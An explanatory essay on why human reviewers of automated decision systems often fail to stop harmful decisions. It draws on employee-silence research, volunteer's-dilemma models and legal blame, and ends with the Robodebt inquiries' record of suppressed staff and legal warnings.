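# Why humans in the loop often fail to stop harmful automated decisions: dissent, job security and institutional pressure

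## What a human in the loop is meant to do, and where the check can break

An automated decision system is software that makes, scores or recommends decisions about people or actions. It uses fixed rules or machine learning, in which a program picks up statistical patterns from past cases. Benefit agencies, insurers, hospitals, police forces and armies use such systems, and many of them keep a human in the loop, a person who must approve the system's decisions or can stop them. Lawmakers and managers count on that person to catch the software's errors, but people in this role often let harmful decisions through, sometimes knowing they are wrong. During Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically raised debts against welfare recipients, some staff at the agency running it warned that the debts were unsound, but the scheme continued.

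In a hypothetical case, an officer at a benefits agency opens a file in which a program has calculated that a claimant owes €2,400. The program counted three months of wages from a job the claimant had already left, because the employer reported the end date late and the program never registered the correction. The officer reads the dismissal letter in the file and knows the debt is wrong.

If she cancels the debt, she overrides the system, which means changing or rejecting its output in one case. If she tells someone with more power that the program mishandles late end dates, she escalates a problem with the system itself. If she does neither, she is silent, which means knowingly withholding a concern about work. The term applies to her only because she has read the letter. A colleague who approves the same figure without opening the letter shows automation bias instead, the tendency to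 accept a machine's output without enough checking. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes an older definition in which the machine's answer becomes a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The two officers look identical on paper because each has approved a debt.

Caseworkers in one Dutch municipality are in a similar position to the imagined officer. A program called Avola applies the written rules on welfare eligibility to each application, and a caseworker then makes the final decision. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) traced the safeguards around Avola through documents, interviews and workshops. The municipality stresses in its public register of algorithms that the caseworker has the last word. A legal adviser from a civil society group pointed out that the register could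 not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They might be short of time, and they might have to write a justification for quality-assurance staff whenever they depart from Avola's answer. The participants included no caseworkers, so these pressures are conjecture, but it is right to ask about them.

People also use "in the loop" for different jobs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) separates a person in the loop, who approves each decision, from a person on the loop, who watches and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews results in bulk. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts the arrangements by how far the person can shape the result. In its example, a route planner can offer the driver one route to accept or refuse, offer several to choose from, or consult the driver throughout.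 A driver who can only accept or refuse can block a route but not change it. A benefits officer is in the same position if the screen has buttons to approve or hold a debt but no way to correct the sum.

### Six steps from error to repair

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a cycle in which people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide whether to act, and intervene. Stopping a harmful system takes more than this for an employee who works under managers, on software that somebody else maintains, and six things have to happen before she can do it.

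1. She notices that something about the output is odd.
2. She judges it to be an error, and not a rule she has failed to understand.
3. She has the power and the time to do something about it.
4. She overrides the case.
5. She escalates the fault.
6. Someone who can change the system listens to her and changes it.

What the officer notices depends on the information she receives. Gaube and colleagues point out that monitoring gets worse when the relevant cues are hidden, late or scattered across several systems. If the dismissal letter had been in another department's database, even a careful officer would have approved the debt.

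Judging the software's output is hard because the organisation usually bought the software on the grounds that it does the job better than the staff. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* that operators must check a machine that replaced them because it outperformed them. When the output is a debt, there is at least a correct amount to check it against. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that people checking general-purpose AI, which drafts reports and summarises evidence on request, lack even this. A summary of a witness statement can contain no false sentence and still mislead through what it leaves out, and police officers have no agreed standard for marking it wrong.

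Sterz and colleagues require that an overseer also have "causal power" over the system or its effects. They warn of pseudo-options, where a person seems able to intervene but makes no difference, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that by default ignores what the person does. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a real case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the grouping, but they had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

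A chain of six steps is fragile even when each step is fairly reliable. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed about 26% of the time (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). At 90% per step, it would still succeed only about 53% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and real steps are not independent, since an officer who expects nobody to listen at step six has less reason to look hard at step one. The order is not strict either, because an officer with no power to override a decision can still escalate it, although the claimant continues to owe the money while the officer waits for a reply.

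### Correcting a case and correcting the system

Overriding a decision corrects one case, while escalating the fault behind it can get the program fixed. Suppose the agency raises 200,000 debts a year and the end-date fault affects one in fifty, which makes 4,000 wrong debts. An officer who handles 20 files a day for 220 days sees 4,400 files, of which about 88 contain the fault. Even if she catches every one, the other 3,912 people depend on whether her colleagues happen to open the letter, and the program will produce another 4,000 wrong debts next year unless someone fixes the fault.

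Gaube and colleagues build this difference into their scheme. Real-time oversight halts or alters single outputs. Systemic oversight retrains or redesigns the system, or changes the work around it, and is usually done by different people. The two connect only when someone doing real-time oversight reports a problem to those doing systemic oversight. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, likewise defines override authority as a formal right to refuse, modify or replace an output, and lists escalation separately, with set triggers, named recipients and response times. An agency can easily grant override authority without setting up an escalation process.

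The best measurements of how rarely people take the second action come from hospitals and predate the current wave of AI. For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003), Tucker and Edmondson observed 26 nurses for a total of 239 hours at nine hospitals, most of them chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. They recorded 194 failures, of which 166 were problems such as missing supplies, broken equipment or wrong information, and the rest were errors. For 93% of the problems, the nurses did what they needed to continue caring for the patient and took the matter no further. Only 7% of their responses brought the cause to anyone's attention, even counting a brief mention to the department responsible. One nurse who did phone another unit about a colleague's mistake began by saying, "I don't want to get anyone in trouble".

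None of this involved an automated decision, and missing bed linen is much less serious than a false debt. But the small stakes make the result more telling, because the nurses kept quiet even though hardly anyone loses a job over linen. They were busy, and they preferred to ask a friendly colleague for help, which protected their reputation for coping and spared them an unpleasant talk with a doctor or manager. Seven of the nine nurses asked about this said they felt gratified when they found a way round an obstacle.

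Hewitt and Chreim (2015), in *Fix and forget or fix and report*, found the same habit in interviews with 40 staff at a teaching hospital in Ontario. An educator described nurses who opened five or six dried-out alcohol swabs in a row, found a wet one and carried on working, until somebody asked why the swabs were dry. Staff had reasons to leave nearly any problem unreported: it had not harmed the patient, it looked like a one-off, or it happened so often that they saw it as part of working in a big hospital.

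Clinicians can correct an AI tool's errors without the underlying fault being fixed. Radiologists in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* described software that repeatedly mistakes nipple shadows and heart-monitor leads on chest X-rays for disease. They recognise these errors easily and want a built-in way to flag them. In *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, a study of software that writes up medical consultations, a clinician reported still reviewing every note and correcting mistakes and missing details. These corrections protect patients one at a time, but they can also hide the fault, because the corrected note looks fine to the next reader and gives the patient no reason to complain.

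Complaints are not a reliable substitute for escalation either. In the Dutch municipality, a complaint goes back to the caseworker who handled the file. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* raises the possibility that staff settle complaints one by one without counting them up, in which case no pattern would appear and nobody would ask the developer for a fix. The municipality's own impact assessment tracked no error rates, and whoever filled it in answered the question about errors by writing that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them.

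A log can link individual corrections to a fault in the system. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks institutions to record every override and analyse the results. With such a record, 88 corrections by one officer would show up as a fault in how the system handles end dates. The checklist has a separate item for authority to halt the entire system "without risk of reprisal", which an officer with full authority to cancel a debt could still lack.

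### Four explanations for a check that fails

Human reviewers may let a harmful decision through because they cannot see the error. They may lack information, the output may look plausible, or automation bias may lead them to trust the system too much. If this is the main problem, better screens, training and more time per case should help. Legal protection for whistleblowers would do almost nothing, because staff cannot report errors they have not noticed.

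Another is that staff see the error and fear the cost of speaking. The cost may be retaliation, meaning punishment for raising a concern, from worse duties to dismissal. It may be smaller and closer to hand. The EDPS notes that operators may hold back from overriding because they dread the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right. Chiodo and colleagues list "lacking courage" among the failures of the human component, beside fatigue and automation bias. That is an odd place to file it. An officer who weighs her rent against a stranger's debt is responding to a price that her employer set. (The same list does have "inappropriate workplace requirements", under external circumstances.)

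The check can also fail when staff raise a concern and nobody acts on it. In this case, the first five steps succeed and the last one fails. If this happens often enough, it leads to futility, the belief that raising a concern will change nothing, and staff stop speaking up. An investigator who arrives after that may find only silence and attribute it to fear. Solving this problem requires someone with a duty to respond to concerns and the power to switch the system off. Stronger protection against dismissal would not solve it.

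The most pessimistic account is that the reviewer never had real power. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call this "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer exists but lacks the time, evidence, authority or incentive to exercise independent judgement. Such a reviewer can still be useful to the organisation as a "moral crumple zone", the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. If this account is right, training or courage will not repair the check, and the organisation has to redesign the job or stop claiming that a human is in control.

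These accounts overlap, and all of them might apply to the same officer. A quota of 60 files a day stops her from noticing errors. When she does notice one, her manager disapproves of the delay, and when she writes a memo, nobody answers. The hospital studies also suggest that people often see fixing the problem as their whole job and don't think of reporting it as their responsibility, which none of the four accounts quite captures. Still, the accounts imply different remedies, so it matters which one best explains the failures in a given place.

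### The kinds of evidence, and the weak point of each

Theories of silence at work suggest why people hold back, but researchers developed most of them in ordinary workplaces, where employees had concerns about a boss or a procedure rather than software. Official inquiries can compel documents and testimony, which makes them the richest source on who knew what. But they begin after a disaster, so they miss the cases where a clerk's memo prevented one. Lawsuits and leaks provide evidence from inside private companies, but the allegations are one-sided, the documents are selected, and settlements leave the facts untested.

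The override rate is the share of outputs that staff change or reject. A low rate is ambiguous evidence of whether human review works. Kasneci and Kasneci note that when staff approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be good or the review may be ceremonial. Override records are also scarce. The systematic review *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* found no study that reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it.

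Experiments can separate causes that occur together in real offices, for instance by showing some participants a wrong recommendation and others none, but volunteers in an experiment on automation bias don't risk their careers. With surveys, researchers can ask people who do face that risk why they kept quiet, but the answers depend on honest memory and leave out errors that respondents never noticed. Tests of remedies come closest to showing what designers of oversight want to know, though it is much easier to measure whether more people report problems than whether fewer people are harmed.

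## Theories of why people who see a fault stay silent

Research on silence at work takes its basic vocabulary from a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman about how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change things, which he called voice. Loyalty makes leaving painful, so a loyal member has more reason to complain first.

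The benefits officer who knows that the program mishandles late end dates can resign, complain, or stay and say nothing. If she resigns, the agency learns very little. In a 1974 essay, reprinted as *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1980), Hirschman contrasted the rich detail in a complaint with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". Her resignation letter might mention a long commute, and her replacement won't know about the fault. Hirschman also conceded that he had treated exit as too easy. He was thinking of firms that had spent time and money training a specialised supplier, but an officer with a mortgage and a pension tied to her years of service faces a similar difficulty in leaving. Someone who can't afford to leave also has more to fear from a manager she has annoyed.

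### The choice as a calculation

Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, a review of the field, puts a weighing of costs and benefits at the centre of the decision to speak. Silence can be a sensible result of it. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, point out that keeping quiet "may make sense" to an employee who expects her manager to react badly and make it harder for her to do her job. In a simple version of the calculation, a person speaks if

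pB + sD > qL

Here p is the chance that someone heeds her, and B is how much she values stopping the harm. The chance that someone punishes her for silence is s, and D is the size of that penalty. The chance of retaliation for speaking up is q, and L is how much she would lose from it.

Suppose the officer would value a repaired program at €20,000 and would lose €60,000 if her employer pushed her out (both amounts are invented). Nobody punishes silence, so s is zero. The table shows what happens as the odds change.

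| Chance of being heeded (p) | Chance of retaliation (q) | Expected gain (pB) | Expected loss (qL) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | €1,000 | €12,000 | Silence |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | €1,000 | €1,200 | Silence |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | €2,000 | €12,000 | Silence |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | €2,000 | €1,200 | She speaks |

Because L is three times B, she speaks only if her chance of being heeded is more than three times her chance of being punished. In this case, cutting her chance of being punished by nine-tenths is not quite enough to make her speak, and doubling her chance of being heeded has almost no effect by itself.

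Her chance of being heeded could easily be as low as 5%. Suppose her team leader passes on half of such warnings, the IT department accepts 40% of those it receives, and the supplier fixes a quarter of the faults that IT sends over. Then only 5% of warnings lead to a fix (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25). Burris and colleagues (2022) argue that people speak up largely to get something corrected, so it matters whether the listener has the power to act. In their first field study, the benefit to the speaker's own work depended on whether the listener was a boss or a peer, and on how competent the listener was. A sympathetic colleague is safe to tell, but usually can't change the software.

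The calculation is different for overriding a single debt. If the officer has the authority to cancel it, p is close to 1. Suppose sparing one claimant is worth only €300 to her, and overriding the debt carries a 1% chance of a reprimand that would cost her €10,000. The expected cost is €100, so she will override it. This is consistent with Tucker and Edmondson's observations of nurses, who nearly always fixed the problem in front of them but hardly ever reported it.

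The result also depends on whose benefit B counts. If each of the agency's 4,000 wrong debts is €2,400, claimants are wrongly charged €9.6 million a year. A 5% chance of preventing that is worth €480,000 to them, 40 times the officer's expected loss of €12,000. They would want her to take the risk, but they won't replace her salary if she loses it.

### How staff come to believe that speaking is pointless

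The officer doesn't know p or q, so she guesses them from what she sees and hears at work. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, tried to explain why whole workforces make the same discouraging guess. *Sounds of Silence*, their shorter account, traces the problem to top managers. Managers dislike bad news about their own decisions, and they find it more threatening and less credible when it comes from subordinates. Many also tacitly assume that staff are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is a sign of an unhealthy organisation.

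Managers who hold these beliefs may conclude that an employee who objects to a planned change feels threatened by it or hasn't understood it. They rarely ask for feedback, and when they do, they mostly ask people who already agree with them. Staff who feel shut out then become less committed, which seems to confirm the managers' low opinion of them. Objections to a new decision system are particularly easy to dismiss in this way, since the system may well threaten the objector's job.

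Morrison and Milliken expect silence to be worse in organisations with many layers of hierarchy, a heavy emphasis on control and a low-cost strategy. Many of the agencies and insurers that buy automated decision systems would fit this description. However, Morrison and Milliken based their argument on earlier research and did not test it on such organisations.

Employees then try to work out what they don't know by talking to each other, which Morrison and Milliken think often makes them too pessimistic. When someone criticises a policy and later misses a promotion, colleagues connect the two events, whether or not they were related, and soon everyone believes that critics get punished. A few ignored suggestions can also persuade people that managers ignore all of them. If the true odds in the officer's agency are those in the last row of the table, where speaking is worth the risk, but office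 gossip has led her to believe the odds in the first row, she will stay silent. So will another officer who has heard the same stories.

An agency could therefore make speaking up safer and see no change for a long time. Managers may not even realise that change is needed, because they can mistake the absence of complaints for agreement. Morrison and Milliken warn that staff who distrust a system are very hard to win back, and that they may respond to a sudden request for honest feedback with cynicism. Their suggestions include the drastic step of bringing in new top managers.

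### Silence without a calculation

Some people never get as far as weighing the odds. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted. They began with interviews in a large corporation, where people held back even suggestions that would have helped the company, and went on to surveys to see whether the same beliefs existed elsewhere. A 2012 blog summary of the paper lists five beliefs that helped to explain silence:

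- Criticising a process means criticising the person behind it.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You should not go over your boss's head.
- You should not embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages your career.

Only the last of these is clearly an estimate of q. The others are closer to rules of politeness. The trade publisher Ragan quotes Detert and Edmondson as writing that people sometimes experience their reluctance as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than intense fear. An employee who feels this way might truthfully tell an investigator that nobody had ever threatened her.

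The belief that you need solid data before speaking up is a particular obstacle when the fault is in software. The officer has one dismissal letter and a suspicion. To show that the program gets one debt in fifty wrong, she would need records from the whole agency, which an ordinary caseworker probably can't search, so if she waits for proof she will probably never report the fault. Going through her boss is also unlikely to work if the boss has a monthly target for debts raised. A guarantee against dismissal would not change either belief, so a manager who wants to hear about faults would have to tell staff explicitly that a hunch is enough and that they may take it to someone other than their boss.

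### When several people know

The officer is probably not the only one who has noticed the problem with end dates. Each witness can leave it to the others to report, so having more witnesses may not make a report more likely. Hirschman thought much apparent apathy about public matters was "considerable interest" combined with the hope that someone else would make the effort.

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this as a game. If at least one of n people volunteers, everyone receives a benefit b. Each volunteer loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody volunteers, everyone gets nothing. Each player would volunteer if she knew nobody else would, but would prefer to let another person do it.

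Suppose that all the players are alike and can't talk, and each stays silent with probability x. In equilibrium, volunteering and staying silent must be equally good for each player, or everyone would switch to the better option. A volunteer gets b − c for certain. A silent player gets b unless all n − 1 others are silent too, so her expected payoff is b(1 − xⁿ⁻¹). Setting the two equal gives

xⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, so x = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

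The chance that all n people stay silent is xⁿ, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). Suppose a person loses half as much by speaking as they gain, so that c/b = 0.5. With two witnesses, each is silent half the time, and the chance that nobody speaks is 0.5² = 25%. With ten, each is silent with probability 0.5^(1/9), about 0.926, and the chance that nobody speaks rises to 0.5^(10/9), about 46%. Adding eight witnesses therefore nearly doubles the chance that the fault goes unreported. As the group grows further, that chance approaches 50%.

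The game also changes the result in the last row of the earlier table. In that row, the officer's expected gain was €2,000 and her expected loss was €1,200, so she would speak if she were the only witness. But if ten colleagues are in the same position and one warning does as much good as ten, the cost-to-benefit ratio is 0.6 and the chance that none of them speaks is about 57%. In the other three rows, the expected loss exceeds the expected gain, so everybody stays silent no matter how many people know.

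In larger groups, people volunteer more than the equilibrium predicts. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, ran the game once with 648 participants in Amsterdam and Valencia, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. The benefit was €10 and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. At the lower cost, 31% of people in groups of three volunteered, almost exactly the equilibrium rate. But 20% volunteered in groups of 15, where the equilibrium rate is about 5%, and 21% did in a group of 103, where it is below 1%. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, while a third of the groups of three had none, the reverse of the predicted effect. She had only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, but an earlier experiment by Goeree and colleagues, which she reviews, also found that larger groups were more likely to produce a volunteer, even though each member was less likely to come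 forward.

The 46% is therefore a poor forecast, but a fault that a hundred people know about may still go unreported. Volunteers in the laboratory gave up €5 or €8 of a €10 gain, no boss was watching, and one volunteer was enough to guarantee success. They also shared in the benefit, whereas a benefits officer gets nothing from a cancelled debt except the knowledge that she did right.

People seem more likely to leave speaking up to others when they would not gain from it themselves. *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) used a game in which one player divides a pot of money and only some of the other players, the insiders, know its size. If the pot is small, a fair offer can look stingy to the outsiders, and insiders gain by telling them the truth before they reject it. If the pot is large, an insider who speaks up helps only the outsiders.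 The 2016 version of the paper reports that insiders did not leave the job to others when they expected to gain from speaking, but did when their only motive was altruism. The officer is in the same position as an insider who knows the pot is large, because speaking up would help only other people.

Diekmann found a clear rational strategy only in a version of the game where players can communicate. Officers who trust each other can agree that one will write the memo, or that all will sign it, which also makes it harder to single anyone out. They are less likely to have that conversation if the agency reviews each file separately and staff work alone against a quota.

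### Legal exposure and the moral crumple zone

Some of the losses in the formula come from legal exposure, which is the risk of being sued, prosecuted or disciplined. This risk differs for the person who overrides a system, the person who goes along with it and the organisation that owns it.

An officer who cancels a debt makes a personal decision, often logged under her name. If the claimant did owe the money, her employer can blame her for the loss. Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* how the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania received this kind of blame. In March 1979, a relief valve there stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level around the core, so the operators inferred it from a tank that remained full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off emergency pumps that had started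 automatically, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. A presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that much of the blame stopped with them. Engineers had designed a control room that misled its users, and managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense, whether or not anyone planned it.

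Going along with the machine is risky too. Elish also discusses the safety driver who faced possible criminal charges after the self-driving Uber car she was monitoring killed a pedestrian. Chiodo and colleagues point out that an outcome is easiest to trace to a human who has only one simple task, such as approving or stopping the result. When a person and a machine work on a decision together, responsibility is much harder to assign. The reviewer with the least influence may therefore be the easiest to hold responsible, and the researchers want courts to be cautious about doing so.

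The law can push a reviewer in either direction, because the danger of overriding adds to qL in the formula and the danger of complying adds to sD. With the numbers in the table's first row, a €60,000 penalty for silence would make speaking the better choice for the officer once the probability of the penalty passed about 18%. But a written warning can also increase her exposure. Once she has sent it, she can no longer say that she didn't know about the fault, and the memo is proof that she approved any later similar debts knowingly. If she has no power to stop approving them, she may decide it is wiser to write nothing down.

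Cancelling one debt costs the agency €2,400, but admitting that the program is faulty could mean refunding €9.6 million for each year it has run, plus compensation and legal fees. An internal warning also creates a record of when managers learned of the problem. Managers can therefore tolerate overrides but be hostile to escalation. They have a reason not to listen, which lowers p, and a reason to discourage further warnings, which raises q. A rule that made concealing a known fault more expensive than admitting it would weaken both reasons.

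### Why some people speak anyway

Some people in the officer's starting position do speak, although under the formula none should. Hirschman had treated voice as a burden until the American protests of 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia and the shooting of students at Kent State University. He came to think that taking part in a cause can be a reward in itself, because working towards a public good is the closest available substitute for having it. He expected this to happen mainly where the public interest is at stake. For example, people complain about a food that is a health hazard, but just stop buying one that tastes worse. Thousands of false debts are surely a matter of public interest too.

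One can add this reward to the left side of the formula as a separate amount, V. In the officer's starting position, V would have to exceed €11,000 before she spoke. Once the chance of retaliation falls to 2%, V only has to exceed €200. The claim that protection from retaliation "still leaves silence" therefore holds for an officer with exactly these values, but it could easily fail in an office of fifty people, because somebody there probably cares a little more than she does and the agency needs only one person to report the fault.

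V can explain any decision, because one can always say it was large if an employee spoke up and small if she didn't. The formula is testable only if researchers measure its terms separately from the decision. *Voice Echoes*, a review announced by the Technical University of Munich, notes that research on constructive voice goes back fifty years, but that scholars have only recently begun to focus on what happens to the people who speak up. An agency therefore can't learn from theory alone whether its staff face a 2% or a 20% chance of retaliation, or whether the staff's own guesses about that risk are roughly accurate.

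## The Robodebt inquiries: staff warnings inside an Australian welfare agency

Australia's Robodebt scheme left an unusually full record of what happens when staff warn their employer. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits through offices called Centrelink, ran the scheme from July 2015 to November 2019. It recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people (The New Daily, 2024). Recipients brought a class action, which the government settled in 2020 by promising refunds and compensation worth A$1.8 billion. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, later obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023).

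### How averaging produces a false debt

A person's benefit depended on her earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office gave DHS only her earnings for the year. The Robodebt program divided the yearly figure by 26 and used the result as her income for every fortnight. If this average was more than she had reported while on benefits, the program treated the gap as a sign of unreported income.

Suppose a student works from July to December and earns $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She claims nothing during that time. In January she returns to her course, claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the tax year, and truthfully reports no wages. She has earned $13,000, which the program spreads over 26 fortnights at $500 each, so she appears to have hidden $500 in every fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 (an invented and simplified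 rule), she seems to have received $200 too much each time:

($500 − $100) × 0.5 × 13 = $2,600

She owes nothing. The program's figure would be right only if she had earned $500 every fortnight of the year, but most benefit recipients had irregular incomes.

DHS had evidence of the problem before the launch. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with amounts that staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed. That figure comes from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Summary of the report*, which the Attorney-General's Department compiled as a guide to the Royal Commission's findings. The figure doesn't show how large the differences were or how many favoured the recipient, but DHS had good reason to find out before using the method on hundreds of thousands of people.

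### The human work that the scheme removed

DHS had matched benefit records against tax data for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch only prompted an officer to review the file. barnoldlaw (2023), a law blog that reproduced the Royal Commission's overview, describes about 20,000 reviews a year, limited to the files that looked most likely to contain an overpayment. The officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to provide more specific pay records. Centrelink also used its legal powers to obtain pay slips or bank statements on people's behalf, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024), the final report of a disciplinary inquiry into officials who worked on Robodebt.

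Under the new scheme, recipients had to find this evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. If they sent nothing, the averaged figure stood, even if the letter had never reached them. The 2015 proposal covered 866,857 people, according to slides in James Cook University's *Justice for Robodebt*. That many cases would have taken about 43 years at the old rate. In a pilot with 2,600 people that year, about 60% did not respond when DHS tried to contact them, far more than the budget plans had assumed. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for the department's most senior official, its secretary Kathryn Campbell, but an internal email in November recorded that it was "not progressing to the Secretary".

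People remained involved in parts of the process. Staff ran a manual version of the scheme from July 2015 while developers built the online system, which started in July 2016. In early 2017, after a public outcry, the minister Alan Tudge restored a manual step before the calculation of any averaged debt. DHS still used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of its debt calculations in the three financial years from mid-2017.

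Putting a person back in the process was not enough, because earlier officers had caught errors by obtaining pay records, and the new procedure let DHS raise a debt without any. Even staff who reviewed disputed decisions had little information or training. Luke Baker, a review officer from 2014 to 2017, testified that the debts arrived without the explanation that the debt team used to provide, and that nobody trained staff to review averaged decisions. He called the premise of the debts "bizarre or magical", according to The Qldr's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*.

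About 80% of the initial letters that DHS sent in the second half of 2016 ended in a debt, and critics described the rest as a "20 per cent error rate". DHS denied that the letters had any error rate. Even the critics' figure understated the errors, because it counted every debt as correct, including the student's $2,600.

### Warnings from the front line

Colleen Taylor was a compliance officer who investigated gaps between reported and recorded income. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk that the process required staff to ignore evidence that people owed nothing. "We are being asked to commit a fraudulent act," she wrote in an email quoted in The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. She then took her concerns to her director and assistant director. The scheme moved to its online phase that July.

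On 25 January 2017, Campbell told all staff by email that DHS had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. The Royal Commission found this to be false. Taylor wrote to Campbell directly and, The Northern Daily Leader reports, accused Centrelink of effectively "stealing" from its customers. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns or with those of another whistleblower. Taylor retired in mid-2017, according to The Canberra Times, more than two years before the scheme stopped.

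She had done nearly everything a human in the loop could be asked to do. She noticed the error, understood it, put it in writing and took it from her supervisor to the top of the department. She was also not the only one with concerns. The exhibit list published by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme includes emails about staff concerns from January 2016 and one with the subject line "Respectful correction to Message from the Secretary".

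Jeannie-Marie Blake, another compliance officer, says she objected to averaging and took her concerns to her superiors. In February 2023 she told the Royal Commission about a customer's suicide and its effect on a colleague, who eventually quit. She also said she had asked Centrelink for a formal apology for how it treated staff during the scheme (SBS, *Centrelink worker gives passionate speech at Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2023).

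In 2026 Blake sued the Commonwealth, Australia's federal government, in the Federal Court. *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (Neilson, 2026) reports her claim that Services Australia, the agency that succeeded DHS, mistreated her because she took part in the Royal Commission. She also alleges mistreatment for speaking up about the scheme's "validity, unfairness and ethics" (quoted in Neilson, *Robodebt whistleblower alleges workplace mistreatment*, 2026). These are one side's allegations, not findings. If a court accepts them, they would show retaliation against a witness after the government had abandoned the scheme and paid compensation.

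A former officer who testified under the pseudonym Craig Simpson described hostility to staff concerns much earlier, when he worked on the scheme from May to December 2015. According to a news report, *Robodebt royal commission*, he described a "total obsession" with performance targets and said managers effectively told staff to "shut up" if they raised concerns. He was recalling events from years before, whereas Taylor's complaints are recorded in emails from the time.

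Warnings backed by an organisation were no more effective. From early 2017 the public-sector union, the CPSU, passed on its members' concerns through media releases, open letters and formal letters to ministers and DHS executives, but received little meaningful response. Tyson Fawcett, a director at the tax office, emailed DHS in 2017 asking it to "cease and desist" from using tax data until it had given assurances about how it used the data. A DHS official replied that the government had asked for measures that relied on the data and that "this work needs to continue" (InDaily, 2022). The data-matching continued even though Fawcett didn't depend on a DHS manager for his job and his agency supplied the data the whole scheme relied on.

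### Legal advice that managers did not want

DHS carried out the scheme, but the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare law. In 2014 a DSS lawyer, Anne Pulford, co-wrote internal advice that a debt based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. DSS officials passed the objection to DHS in January 2015. Mark Withnell, the DHS manager in charge of the proposal, sent their points to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". He then returned a draft brief after removing the words "smoothing" and "averaging" and any mention of a change in the law.

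The version that the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed in February stated that the plan required legislation. The proposal that went to the Cabinet's budget committee in March omitted that requirement and any mention of averaging, and said there would be "no change to how income is assessed". According to the Royal Commission, DHS dealt with the legal objection by removing the part at issue from its description of the plan.

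The issue came up again in January 2017, when newspapers were full of complaints and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, had begun an inquiry. Campbell's stand-in asked for legal advice on averaging. DHS had never obtained any on how the scheme used it. The Royal Commission found that Campbell stopped work on the request because she was worried that the Ombudsman might discover the scheme was unlawful. A lawyer named Gladman testified that he had called the arguments for averaging "weak" and urged DHS to consult the government's law office, the Australian Government Solicitor. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'* (2023) reports that Ms Carmody, the colleague he said he told, did not recall him raising legal concerns.

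Annette Musolino, DHS's chief lawyer, never advised executives in writing to get an outside legal opinion. The Royal Commission inferred that she knew Campbell and her deputy Malisa Golightly did not want that advice, because an outside lawyer would probably confirm that averaging was unlawful. They would also have struggled to explain why they had ignored a written recommendation. The Commission did not believe Musolino's claim that she had relied on a colleague to gather her lawyers' replies and had not read one of the key advices.

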